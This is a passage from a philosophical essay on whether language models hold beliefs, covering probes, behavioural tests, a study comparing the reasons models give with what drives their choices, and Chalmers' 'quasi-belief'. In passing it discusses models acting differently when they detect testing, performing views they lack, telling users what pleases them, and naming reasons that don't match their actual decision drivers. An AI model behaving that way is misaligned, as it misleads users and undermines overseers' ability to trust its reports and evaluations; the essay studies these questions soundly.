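How much probes matter here depends on the theory of belief. Representationalists treat probes as central evidence. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* suggests that the representationalist question about models will be easier to answer than the interpretationist one, since researchers have "perfect internal access" to models but much less evidence about their behaviour than about people's. Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that the right pattern of behaviour is enough for belief, as do dispositionalists, who identify beliefs with tendencies to behave in certain ways. On both views, a probe can neither vindicate nor refute beliefs. DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems.

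Friedman and Duede argue that even researchers who care about inner states should start with behaviour. The usual method is to list what beliefs do, then look for an internal state that does those things. They consider this method too fragile, because different kinds of state, such as belief and acceptance, can fit the same list until researchers vary the setting.

They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to find objects in the dark, and adjust them when another fish's field interferes. Researchers studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only by watching the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

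Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They also want tests severe enough that a model would almost certainly fail them if it lacked the ability in question. In one experiment they describe, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted.

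Friedman and Duede admit that the models may not hold the beliefs they state, and say that we can describe the result without mentioning beliefs. That description is enough for someone who wants to know whether long conversations make a model less predictable, but it doesn't show whether the model has beliefs.

The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that behaviour alone can't distinguish conviction from performance. One model might choose the reusable fork because the debate persuaded it, and another because it is playing someone whom the debate would have persuaded. If the second model plays the part well, the two will behave alike in every conversation. Varying the setting helps only if the second model stops performing in some setting, and Friedman and Duede themselves note that a model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested.

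Inconsistent behaviour is ambiguous too. A model that changes its answer to suit each user may have no stable belief, or, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* suggests, it may have a stable goal of pleasing people and say things it doesn't believe. An internal state that still matched the original answer while the model's words changed would favour the second explanation.

This reply shows that behaviour isn't enough, but it doesn't show that current probes can provide the missing evidence, since their readings also change in some kinds of role-play. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods either. They distinguish their view from that of Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that studying a model's mechanisms is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. Researchers could sensibly use behaviour to identify hypotheses worth testing, and internal evidence to choose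 between those that predict the same behaviour.

### The reasons models give

A study by Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, shows how far the behavioural route can go. They asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option scored low, medium or high on four attributes. They then fitted a simple formula to each model's choices:

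logit Pr(A) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f.

Here d_f is how much better option A is than option B on attribute f, counting low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. The weight β_f measures how strongly that attribute affects the model's choices, and β₀ allows for a general preference for the option labelled A. The table gives an invented case with β₀ = 0.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
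|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Medium | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safety | Medium | Low | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adherence | Low | High | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Durability | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.5, so the model should choose A with a probability of about 0.82. Efficacy contributes most, so it is the main reason under the formula. If the model chooses A but gives safety as its reason, its explanation conflicts with the formula. Experimenters can check which is right by removing one attribute at a time. According to the formula, the probability of choosing A should fall to 0.50 without efficacy, but only to 0.62 without safety.

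Freedman and Toni tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning, on choices about drugs, public policy and software. On new cases, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices, but its top attribute matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the formula's top two attributes contributed similar amounts (42% of cases) than when one contributed clearly more (11%).

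They also looked at 314 cases in which the two reasons differed. Removing the attribute the formula identified changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the one the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time. The formula was therefore usually a better guide to what drove the choice. But when one of the four attributes was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random.

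Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have at most "superficial belief", a weak pattern of priorities limited to decisions of this kind. "Belief" may be partly the wrong word, because a high weight for efficacy could mean either that the model believes efficacy does most for patients or that it cares more about efficacy, and its choices don't distinguish the two.

The study partly answers the objection about performance, because it detected a gap between what models said and what drove their choices without examining the models' internals. This was possible because the experimenters controlled every attribute of the options. The method would not expose a model that consistently chose as some character would, since the formula would describe the character's priorities.

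### Quasi-beliefs

Some researchers prefer to talk about what models do without first settling whether the models have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes the term "quasi-belief" for this purpose. A system quasi-believes that p if we can interpret its behaviour as believing that p. Interpretationists offer the same definition as a theory of belief, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what the new term means.

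The term "quasi-belief" is useful for discussing, say, which operating system a model takes itself to be writing code for. But Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we still need to know whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. Congdon also points out that a model's quasi-beliefs can reverse as soon as someone asks it to play a villain, which makes them less useful for describing its psychology.

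Quasi-beliefs can't vindicate folk psychology, because eliminativists never denied that we can interpret people as believers. Jay quasi-believes that Sally will be at the party even if Churchland is right about what goes on in Jay's brain.
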